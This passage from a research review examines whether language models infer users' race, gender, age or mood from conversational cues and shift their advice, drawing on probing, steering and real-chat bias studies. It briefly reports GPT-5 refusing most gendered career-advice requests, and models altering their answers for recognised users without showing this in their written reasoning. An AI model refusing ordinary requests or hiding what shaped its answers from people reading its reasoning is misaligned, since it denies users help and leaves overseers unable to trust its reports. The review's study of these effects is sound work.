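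| Group suggested by the cues | Correlation with change in plots | Correlation with change in share of group-associated films |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Asian | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| White | 0.34 | – |
| Male | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Female | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Child | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Adolescent | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Adult | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Older adult | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The correlation of 0.87 means the signal accounts for about 76% of the variation in how much the plots changed. It is the highest of 80 correlations across the five models, so it isn't typical. Correlations were generally weaker where the recommendations changed less, partly because there is little variation to explain when the films hardly change.

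The main uncertainty is whether the models infer the user's identity or only respond to the topic. A mention of Kwanzaa suggests that the user is Black, but it also introduces Black culture as a topic, so a model could recommend related films without inferring anything about the user, with the topic acting as a proxy for identity. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations, and they don't claim that the models inferred anyone's identity.

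### When two cues appear together

The researchers also combined cues from two categories, such as race and age, in one conversation. Together, the cues changed the plots by 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if one set of cues changed the plots by 0.20 and the other by 0.10, both together would change them by about 0.19 to 0.22 instead of 0.30.

The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, which suggests that they partly compete for places, perhaps because the list has room for only five films. But some of the shortfall may come from the measure, because any rewording of a conversation can change a few recommendations, and adding the separate effects counts that incidental change twice. When the researchers instead counted films associated with one of the two categories, the difference between the combined effect and the sum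 was almost zero on average.

The result also doesn't carry over to other tasks. In the experiment with biographies, little schooling and Iranian origin together lowered Claude 3 Opus's accuracy by far more than the sum of their separate effects.

### Removing the signal

The signal and the recommendations could be correlated because both depend on something else in the conversation. Removing the signal is a stronger test. If deleting one component of the model's activity changes the recommendations, and deleting a random component of the same size doesn't, the recommendations must have depended on the first component. A probe can't show this, because it can detect information that no later part of the model uses.

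Yan and colleagues averaged the difference between cued and neutral activity over many conversations to find a direction for each category, such as race. They then subtracted the part of the activity that lay along this direction while the model wrote its answer:

new activity = h − α × (v · h) × v

Here h is the original activity, v is the direction scaled to a length of 1, and v · h is the amount of activity along v. Setting α to 1 deletes that component exactly. Setting it to 5, the highest value tested, reverses the component and quadruples its size, so "removal" is a misleading name for the strongest version.

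In Qwen3-8B, exactly deleting the race direction lowered the share of films associated with a racial group by 5.9 percentage points when the conversation also had age cues, and by 1.9 points when it had gender cues. Random deletions of matching size did not lower the share in either case. This is good evidence that the model used the direction, although the direction could still represent a topic.

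Exact deletion wasn't clearly a better remedy than telling the model to ignore race, which lowered the same shares by 4.9 and 4.4 points. At higher strengths, the internal method lowered them by up to 13.0 and 9.2 points. On Mistral, the instruction to ignore race sometimes made the recommendations more stereotypical.

Selective removal, which should reduce the effect of one category and leave the other alone, often failed. The researchers tried it in 18 settings, across three models and three pairs of categories, with each category in a pair taking a turn as the target. The share of films associated with the target fell significantly in seven settings, and the other category stayed unchanged in only three of those. The method worked best in Mistral, where removing the gender direction cut the share of gender-associated films by 16.9 points and barely affected race-associated ones. In Qwen3-8B,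 removing the race direction also cut the share of age-associated films by 10.4 points. These counts somewhat favor the method, because the researchers reported each setting at the removal strength that worked best for the target.

Successful removal isn't always desirable either. A child may need different films from an adult, and someone who has been talking about Kwanzaa may want films about Black families. Yan and colleagues treat the technique as a way to diagnose models and don't consider it ready for products. They didn't check whether a probe could still detect the user's group after the removal.

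### Reducing stereotypes while keeping recognition

A model sometimes needs to recognize a demographic group, for instance to translate a name correctly. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether they could reduce stereotyping in Gemma-2-9B without damaging this ability. They measured recognition by how accurately the model matched names to a race or gender. To measure bias, they had the model assign a race or gender to 41 occupations and calculated how far its answers were from an even split.

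They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They estimated which features most affected the model's answers when it matched names to groups, then switched those features off. Racial bias about occupations fell by 34.2%, while accuracy at recognizing race from names changed by only about 2%. Gender bias fell by 6.1%, and accuracy rose slightly. These results suggest that at least some of the processing behind the stereotypes is separate from the processing that recognizes the group.

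The same method increased bias on education. When the model had to name the level of education that each occupation requires, its bias rose by 75.5%, measured against US employment statistics, as it began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost every occupation. Choosing features by their correlation with education levels instead reduced this bias by about 31%. On race, where the method succeeded overall, bias fell for engineers and developers but rose for janitors and carpenters. A developer would therefore have to test each intervention on the specific trait and task.

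The experiment shows that a model can keep its knowledge of a group while relying on it less for stereotypes. It used word lists and involved no users, so it doesn't show that users in that group would get better answers.

### A signal without an effect on the decision

In other cases, a model encodes a strong demographic signal that makes no visible difference to its output. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications, identical within each pair except that one applicant's name was typical of White Americans and the other's of Black Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with typically White names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names.

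Inside the model, the average difference between the groups grew from layer to layer, then almost disappeared at the last one. The researchers multiplied this difference by up to 40 and added it to the middle layers while the model processed 32 approved applications with White names. At the highest multiples, nearly all the approvals became denials.

Gemma can therefore react to the signal, but in normal use it didn't. The researchers read this as evidence that training suppresses a bias without removing it. That is plausible, but a signal 40 times its normal size puts the model in a state it would never reach by reading a name. The researchers also found that differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect, but those differences were smaller, so adding them disturbed the model less. The applicants also weren't the model's users. Still, the experiment is a good example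 of information that a researcher can read in a model but that made no measurable difference to its ordinary decisions.

### Salary advice and book suggestions in larger models

Outside researchers usually can't read the internal activity of the leading commercial models, but they can compare a model's advice with its later description of the user. In 2026, the writer who measured the effect of emojis did this in small, informal tests of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, and posted the results on the forum LessWrong.

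In one test, one user talked over several messages about Aspen and boarding school, while another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same salary question, and the model was asked to estimate the user's income only after it had answered. Gemini estimated $800,000 to $1 million for the first user and about $85,000 for the second, but its salary advice was $147,500 and $145,000. The income estimates differed roughly tenfold, while the advice differed by about 2%. Claude showed a similar pattern, and GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income.

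Names had little effect on practical advice. When asked to invent characters, the models gave one called José an income of about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000. But when users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed $4,000 a month for both. When users with six different names asked about chest symptoms, all 40 replies urged them to seek medical evaluation.

Writing style did affect suggestions about leisure. A cheerful request with an emoji and exclamation marks led to more suggestions of romance novels, while a plain version led to more science fiction and thrillers. Users whose style seemed feminine got travel suggestions that emphasized safety and wellness, while those whose style seemed masculine got more suggestions for adventure and nightlife.

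The author guesses that training has left the models' social associations in place but restricts their use where it would obviously be discrimination, as in salary or medical advice. The mortgage experiment fits this idea, as does the contrast with smaller models, where the author's steering towards higher socioeconomic status raised salary recommendations by 141%. But that comparison changes the method as well as the model, and directly altering a model's activity may have a much stronger effect than a remark about Aspen.

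A simpler explanation is also possible: the salary for a job depends mainly on the job, so the user's wealth gives a model little reason to change its answer. The models might have given the same salary advice even without training against discrimination. A request for a book, by contrast, has no standard answer, and a cheerful message might lead a model to recommend a lighter book regardless of the writer's gender.

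Career advice would be a better test of the guess, because the question is open-ended and discrimination would be obvious. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) ran this test on the older GPT-5 in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*. GPT-5 responded to more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" with a refusal and a request for more context. But when its memory included sports that people associate with men, it chose the stereotypically male job from a pair in 82.7% of cases.

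The corresponding figure for sports associated with women was 62.5%. The paper's text describes this as the share of male jobs, but a caption suggests that it is the share of jobs matching the stereotype for each gender. The gap in male jobs is about 20 points under the first reading and about 45 under the second, which is large in either case.

Someone who likes boxing may want physical work, which could reasonably affect career advice, so gender may not explain the whole gap. But the result is evidence against the idea that training reliably keeps gendered cues out of career advice. GPT-5 may have learned to avoid explicit requests based on gender without learning to disregard hints. The LessWrong tests found the reverse pattern, in which advice changed when users said they were women but not when they signed with a woman's name. The guess fits some tasks and models, but neither set of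 results establishes a general rule.

A model might estimate a user's income only when asked, in which case the estimate would be weak evidence of what affected the earlier answer. Asking can also change what a researcher wants to measure. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that asking models to rate their own emotional state shifted the internal signal for that state.

### Age and gender in the voice

Speech gives a model cues that text doesn't, and here too the model may detect more than it uses. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that accept spoken input. They kept the words the same, varied the age or gender of a synthetic voice, and checked whether the models could identify the speaker's group and whether their answers changed with it.

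When asked directly, the models correctly identified the gender of an average of 95% of female speakers and 83% of male ones. They used gender much less when asked to tailor an answer to the voice. Given a choice between men's and women's versions of the same product, such as a razor, they picked the women's version for about 66% of women and 49% of men. They rarely made mistakes when a line of text stated the speaker's gender, so the task itself wasn't too hard.

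In another test, the models weren't asked to tailor their replies. They chose between a reply that fitted a stereotype of the speaker's group and one that contradicted it, so a balanced model would choose the stereotypical reply about half the time. The table gives percentages for elderly speakers.

| Model | Elderly speakers identified | Stereotyped choices, voice only | Stereotyped choices, age also stated in text |
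|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Audio | 96.3 | 60.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.1 | 53.1 | 85.3 |
| Voxtral | 13.4 | 48.8 | 75.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.0 | 44.3 | 54.2 |

Qwen3-Omni usually identified elderly speakers by voice, but its choices were almost balanced until the text stated the speaker's age. Voxtral also seemed fair when it had only the voice, but it rarely identified the speaker as old. Neither result shows that a model had learned to disregard age. Training speech models to make better use of the voice could increase stereotyping along with helpful personalization.

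A voice also carries signs of fear, irritation or fatigue, but this study covered only age and gender. The models chose between prepared replies, so the results don't show how often they would express a stereotype in their own words.

### From demographic traits to states of mind

Most of the internal evidence concerns race, gender, age, education and class, in open models with fewer than 25 billion parameters. It is much weaker evidence of whether the largest models act on a guess that someone is anxious, confused or eager for praise. Even the demographic evidence comes mainly from scripted cues, and models seem to infer less about users' demographics from real chats.

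Mental states are harder to study this way. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used sentences like "I'm a woman, and my neighbor is rich" to train a probe to separate the user's traits from the neighbor's. An emotion usually affects the wording of a whole message, so the user's feelings are harder to separate from the tone of the conversation. In the emoji experiment, a probe for mood only partly distinguished the two. A user who calmly asks for help with an angry letter could therefore register as angry.

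Asking the model isn't a dependable alternative. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, studied models' impressions of the people who wrote their prompts, using a psychological theory that describes stereotypes in terms of warmth and competence. The models reported these impressions inconsistently, but linear probes could read them more consistently. The impressions also helped predict the quality of a reply and how much it hedged, though this doesn't show that they caused the difference in quality. These impressions are closer to a judgment about a user's knowledge than inferences about age or gender are.

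Some causal evidence concerns mental states, including the experiments that steered a model's assumption that a user wants validation. One informal example, in *What gives you away*, links a demographic trait to an assumed emotion. A user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding an emoji changed the probe's reading of the user's gender from male to female, and the reply put more emphasis on anxiety and reassurance. Steering the model's activity back towards "male" while keeping the emoji removed the extra emphasis. If this held up over many messages, it would show a model using gender as evidence of distress, but the result comes from a single message to a very small model.

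For the largest models, the evidence still comes from their behavior. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told models that the user was a particular real or invented person, then set them tasks to which the user's identity was irrelevant. Claude Sonnet 5 was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would stick to its own decisions when the user was a prominent figure in AI than when the user was an ordinary member of the public. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 were less confident when the user was Amanda Askell, an Anthropic researcher, than when the user was an ordinary person. An AI judge found that models explicitly mentioned recognizing the user in only 0.84% of trials in the main experiment, so someone reading their written reasoning would have missed nearly all of the effect.

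These effects show that a large model can adjust its answers to a user without any sign of this in its written reasoning. They come from recognizing particular people, so they don't show that models treat social groups differently. Developers have the access to a model's internals needed to test whether it adjusts to a user's worry. They could take many pairs of messages like the two about ibuprofen, find the internal direction that separates worried users from confident ones, and delete it while the model answers. If worried users then got the kidney warning more often, and a random deletion of the same size made no difference, that would mean the model had been leaving the warning out partly because of that signal.

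## Testing for bias in real conversations

Most of the experiments so far used invented biographies or scripted cues, which may signal a user's identity more plainly than ordinary chats do. Two studies instead added a request for advice to the end of real people's conversations with language models. Their conclusions seem to conflict, because one reports widespread sensitivity to users' identities and the other reports minimal differences between groups.

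### Real chats followed by requests for advice

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models. The participants also reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other traits. The researchers added each of more than 500 questions to the end of every conversation. The questions were about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts or salaries. In one, a user who has had a fever for a few weeks asks whether to go to the emergency room. The right answer to each question was meant to be the same no matter who asked, and a doctor checked this for the medical questions.

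The researchers tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. They recorded each model's probability of answering "Yes" to yes-or-no questions and the figure it recommended for salary questions.

Their sensitivity score counts how many questions a model answers differently for two groups, such as women and men. For each question, a regression estimates the difference while controlling for the type of conversation and usually for other traits, such as age and ethnicity. The question counts as sensitive if the difference is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

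sensitivity score = questions with a significant difference ÷ all questions on that subject

If identity made no difference, about 5% of questions would still count as sensitive. The share exceeded 50% on some subjects for Black users compared with White users, and for women compared with men.

The bias coefficient measures whether the differences consistently go the same way, for example whether a model is more likely to advise women than men to see a doctor across all the medical questions. For yes-or-no questions, it is a change in the log odds. A coefficient of 0.1, roughly the top of the scale on the charts for gender and ethnicity, would raise a 50% chance of a given answer to about 52.5%.

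The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a model is 4 points more likely to say "Yes" to women on half of the medical questions and 4 points less likely on the other half. With enough data, every question would count as sensitive, but the bias coefficient would be close to zero.

Kearney and colleagues did find some consistent differences. Both models recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users than to White ones, though the largest average difference was just over $400. Both were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits. On medical questions, they were generally more likely to advise non-White users to seek care, so the gaps didn't always disadvantage minorities. On legal questions, though, the groups that did better with Llama tended to do worse with Qwen.

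### A second test with other models

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Vera Neplenbroek and colleagues largely repeated the test in June 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. They used PRISM and 26,521 conversations from the Community Alignment Dataset, whose participants lived in India and the United States. They recorded each model's final answer instead of a probability, averaged the answers to 50 questions on each subject, and compared the averages between groups.

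The groups differed significantly in 136 of 240 comparisons at the stricter 1% level, but the differences were small. Where salary advice differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. On the other subjects, the largest gap was 4.9 percentage points, for benefits. Salary advice could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

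That last comparison makes the group gaps look smaller than they are, because the most extreme pair among thousands of conversations will almost always differ more than two averages do. A better comparison is the typical difference between two users. For Gemma, this was about $1,500 to $1,700, so a gap of $342 is still small.

The researchers also asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess PRISM users' traits from their conversations. The table compares its scores, which are roughly percentages of correct guesses, with the scores it would get by always guessing the most common group.

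| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the most common group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |

Kimi beat this simple rule only for gender and English proficiency, and it never guessed that anyone was 55 or older. Linear probes on Gemma and Llama usually beat simple guessing but were still inaccurate, unlike the probes that earlier researchers tested on artificial conversations.

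These results make it less likely that accurate guesses about identity explain most of the variation in advice, but they don't rule out an effect from wrong guesses. A model that misclassifies a 60-year-old as a student might still give that person the advice it would give a student.

### How both results can be true

Much of the apparent disagreement is between significance and size. With thousands of conversations, a significance test can detect a very small difference. Suppose salary advice has a standard deviation of $1,500 between conversations, and each group has 4,000 conversations. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is:

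$1,500 × √(2 ÷ 4,000) ≈ $34

A gap of $100 would be about three standard errors from zero, so it would be clearly statistically significant, but it is only about 0.1% of a $90,000 salary. The two studies roughly agree in dollars, since the largest gap Kearney and colleagues found for ethnicity or gender is close to the average in the later study.

Averaging explains more of the disagreement. Neplenbroek and colleagues describe their largest gaps as at most two questions in 50 answered differently, but this is a net figure, in which differences in opposite directions cancel out. Their averages are therefore comparable to the bias coefficient and can be small even when the sensitivity score is high.

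The studies also measured answers differently. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 62% to 60%, a model that always gives its most likely answer will still answer "Yes," and the later study would record no change. But most chat products choose their words partly at random, so this shift would mean two fewer "Yes" answers per 100 users. Final answers can also exaggerate a small shift, because a fall from 51% to 49% changes the most likely answer from "Yes" to "No."

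The choice of questions probably raised Kearney's sensitivity scores. For the medical and legal questions, the researchers selected the versions about which each model was most uncertain, and answers to these are the easiest to change. A model may be much less sensitive on questions with a clear answer.

Some of the differences may come from the models, because no model appeared in both studies. In Kearney's experiment, older users got lower salary recommendations than younger ones, but in the later study younger users got slightly lower ones, so neither result can be a general rule about how language models treat age.

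### Topic and emotion as explanations

To find out what did affect the advice, Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to predict it from users' traits, the conversation's topic and features of the text such as politeness and readability. Topic was generally the strongest predictor. For example, salary recommendations tended to be higher after conversations about luxury travel and lower after those about tight budgets or job hunting. Users who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor. After a conversation about abortion, Gemma's legal answers were more favorable to the user, while Qwen's were less favorable.

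Topic still left much of the variation in PRISM unexplained. Gemma's salary advice to two users from the same group who had discussed the same topic differed by $1,483 on average. The difference was $25 larger for users from different groups who had discussed the same topic, and $194 larger for users from the same group who had discussed different topics.

Of the variables in these regressions, the emotion expressed in the conversation is the closest to a user's mental state. A classifier scored the user's and the model's messages for 27 emotions, including sadness, anger and nervousness. A one-standard-deviation increase in an emotion's score was associated with an average change of $14 to $33 in salary advice, depending on the model and dataset, and a change of at most $137. Users' demographic traits had average coefficients of $13 to $55. On yes-or-no questions, no emotion had a coefficient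 above 0.74 percentage points. So ordinary variation in emotional tone had little effect on this kind of advice.

If most conversations contain almost no fear, an openly frightened message could be many standard deviations above average and have a correspondingly larger effect. The answers were limited to "Yes," "No" or a single number, so they couldn't become gentler or leave out a warning, which are the main ways a chat system might adapt to a worried user. The classifier may also misread emotions, as SpanEmo did with African American English.

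The comparison also seems to overstate the effect of topic relative to emotion. The largest topic coefficient for salary was $4,617. According to the paper, all features were on the same standardized scale, but no topic appeared in more than 1% of the Community Alignment conversations. If the coefficient were on that scale, discussing the topic would change the recommended salary by at least $49,000, more than twice the largest difference between any two conversations. The topic figures therefore probably show the full effect of discussing a topic, while the emotion figures show the effect of a one-standard-deviation change.

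### A group gap without a guess about the group

Job hunting illustrates how a topic can act as a proxy. Younger people in PRISM discussed it more often, and such conversations went with lower salary recommendations. Suppose a model recommends $89,000 for a job if the user has been talking about job hunting and $90,000 otherwise, whatever the user's age. If 30% of younger users and 10% of older ones have talked about it, the average recommendations are:

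Younger users: 0.30 × $89,000 + 0.70 × $90,000 = $89,700

Older users: 0.10 × $89,000 + 0.90 × $90,000 = $89,900

The $200 gap arises without any inference about age. The rule from the anger example applies here too, with the topic in place of the false label:

group gap = difference in how often the groups discuss the topic × effect of the topic

The gap may still be unfair. An earlier conversation about looking for work is irrelevant to what this job should pay, and the model's mistake harms younger people more often, though they can't see that it has happened. Whether such an effect is unfair depends largely on whether the earlier topic is relevant to the current question. If a user has already mentioned chest pain, the model should be quicker to recommend a doctor, even if one group mentions chest pain more often.

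The model might also be inferring something other than age. It could infer a state of mind, such as that the job hunter is desperate and willing to accept less. The $200 gap would then come from adaptation, without any guess about the user's group. Or the model might associate words about job hunting with lower salaries. Removing the earlier conversation would eliminate the gap in either case, so comparing results with and without it can't distinguish the two explanations. Neither study measured what the models assumed about users' wants or feelings.

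An instruction to avoid bias may not help with a gap that comes from the topic, because the model may have no assumption about the group to correct. Neplenbroek and colleagues told Llama and Qwen to consider possible biases based on user characteristics and to be fair to every group. The number of significant gaps fell from 16 to 9 on political questions but stayed at 18 on salary, where the average gap barely changed, from $334 to $336.

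### What controlling for topic can hide

A researcher could control for topic by comparing only users who had discussed the same thing. In the job-hunting example, the gap would disappear, because job hunters of both ages get $89,000 and everyone else gets $90,000. This comparison correctly shows that the model treats both age groups alike after the same kind of conversation, but younger people's recommendations are still $200 lower on average.

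Now suppose the model also recommends $50 less to younger users regardless of topic. The total gap is $250, but only $50 remains after controlling for topic. A study should report both the overall difference between the groups ($250) and the difference in treatment within a topic ($50).

Controlling for topic can hide an inference about age. A model might infer from job hunting that a user is young and lower its recommendation as a result. It would then assume that older job hunters are young too, so comparing older and younger job hunters would show no age gap.

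It is unclear how much topic explains the gaps between groups in real conversations. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their regressions, the estimated influence of demographic traits fell by 15.1% on average. The average fall was about 9% in PRISM, where people chose what to say, and 21% in the Community Alignment Dataset, where most opening messages came from a preset list. If topic were acting as a proxy for demographic traits, the fall should have been larger in PRISM. The Community Alignment Dataset's finer categories may explain the difference, since it has 560 topics to PRISM's 22. The regression method also shrinks coefficients, so adding a strong predictor could have reduced the others for purely statistical reasons.

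### Names, stated identities and chat histories

A researcher's choice of cue can change both the size and the direction of a gap. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber et al.) tested seven models with six kinds of cue. The table shows some of the average gaps, with asterisks marking those significant at the 1% level. A positive figure means a higher salary, or more frequent advice to seek medical care, for the group named first.

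| Cue | Salary, 55 and over minus 18–34 | Advice to seek care, 55 and over minus 18–34 (points) | Advice to seek care, Black minus White (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity stated by the user | +$7,849* | +13.1* | +8.9* |
| Identity stated in the system prompt | +$5,286* | +10.5* | +5.3* |
| Chat history written by a person | −$177 | +0.3 | +1.3* |
| Chat history written by a model | +$276 | −1.6* | −0.3 |
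| Name given by the user | +$58 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Name in the system prompt | +$78 | +0.8 | +0.2 |

Stating an age made a large difference to salary advice, even though the questions already gave the user's qualifications and experience. Across 24 combinations of task and trait, identities stated by the user produced significant gaps in 20, chat histories written by people in nine, and names in the system prompt in only one. Another cue produced the same pattern of significant differences as the chat histories in only two of those nine cases.

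*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, chat histories and stated identities in 14.8 million prompts. The prompts put medical, legal and salary questions to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, one cue suggested an advantage for Black users and another suggested an advantage for White users, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Some of these reversals were small. GPT-5.2's average salary recommendations for Black users ranged from 0.1% below to 1.8% above those for White users, depending on the cue.

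The researchers also asked the models to guess each user's race. The models identified fewer than 2% of Black users as Black from their chat histories. Llama identified 14.5% from African American English, GPT-5.2 identified 9.7% and OLMo identified none. Yet OLMo had the largest gaps between its answers to that dialect and its answers to standard English. A user's dialect can therefore change a model's advice even when the model shows no sign of recognizing the user's race.

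Mistaken guesses may also matter. When GPT-5.2 guessed that a user was Black, it recommended $1,239 more than when it guessed that the user was White, after adjusting for reading level and the cue itself. A cue meant to suggest a Black user was associated with only $238 more. But the $1,239 difference is weak evidence because it isn't marked as significant in another analysis in the same paper.

Reading level was a significant predictor in all nine combinations, but this may partly reflect whether the prompt included a chat history. The regressions compared versions of the same question, so reading level varied only because of the added cue. Chat histories raised it by about five school grades and made the prompts several times longer, partly because they included the model's own earlier replies. With millions of prompts, even a tiny effect would also be statistically significant. For GPT-5.2's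 legal answers, a difference of one school grade was associated with a change of only 0.2 percentage points.

### Choosing a test

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues to a user's identity and checking what else each one changes. Realistic cues also vary in length, topic and tone. Simple cues isolate an identity well but can be unrealistic, so the right choice depends on what the researcher wants to know.

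| Question | Suitable test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does telling the model one's identity change its advice? | Add only that statement to the same request | What happens to users who don't state it |
| Does a name or dialect change the advice? | Vary only the name or dialect | Whether the model inferred an identity |
| Do groups get different advice after ordinary conversations? | Use many real conversations, without controlling for topic | What causes the difference |
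| Does the model treat groups differently after similar conversations? | Match the conversations by topic | Differences that arise through the choice of topic |
| Does the model act on an inferred mental state? | Change the inference inside the model and compare the answers | How often this happens in ordinary use |

Even tests with real conversations are only partly realistic. PRISM's participants were paid, and the researchers asked them to discuss their values or a controversial subject in about 60% of the conversations. The final question came from someone else and usually had nothing to do with the earlier conversation. It was also worded the same way for everyone, so these tests can't detect bias that depends on how people phrase their own requests.

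### How many conversations a small gap requires

The number of conversations needed depends on the size of the gap and on how much advice varies within each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level, a researcher needs roughly this many independent conversations in each group:

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ gap)²

Gemma's salary advice to two users who had discussed different topics differed by about $1,680 on average, which implies a standard deviation of roughly $1,500 if the recommendations follow a bell curve. Detecting a gap of $883 would take about 50 conversations per group, and a gap of $342 would take about 300. A gap of $100, roughly the size of the gender differences in PRISM, would take 3,600 per group. PRISM is barely large enough for that, and the number needed is actually higher because each participant contributed nearly six conversations, which are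 likely to resemble one another.

Asking more questions after the same conversations doesn't solve the problem. Weeber and colleagues used only five real conversations per group, which by the same formula is enough to reliably detect only gaps of about $2,700 or more. They counted every answer separately in their significance tests, so some of the significant gaps for chat histories may reflect a few unusual conversations. Tonneau and colleagues generated a million salary prompts from each collection of chats, but the prompts contained only 200 different conversations, 100 from Black users and 100 from White users, which is enough to detect a gap of about $600.

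A study of distressed users would need far more conversations. If 2% showed clear signs of distress, a researcher would have to collect about 15,000 from each group to find the 300 needed to detect a $342 gap.
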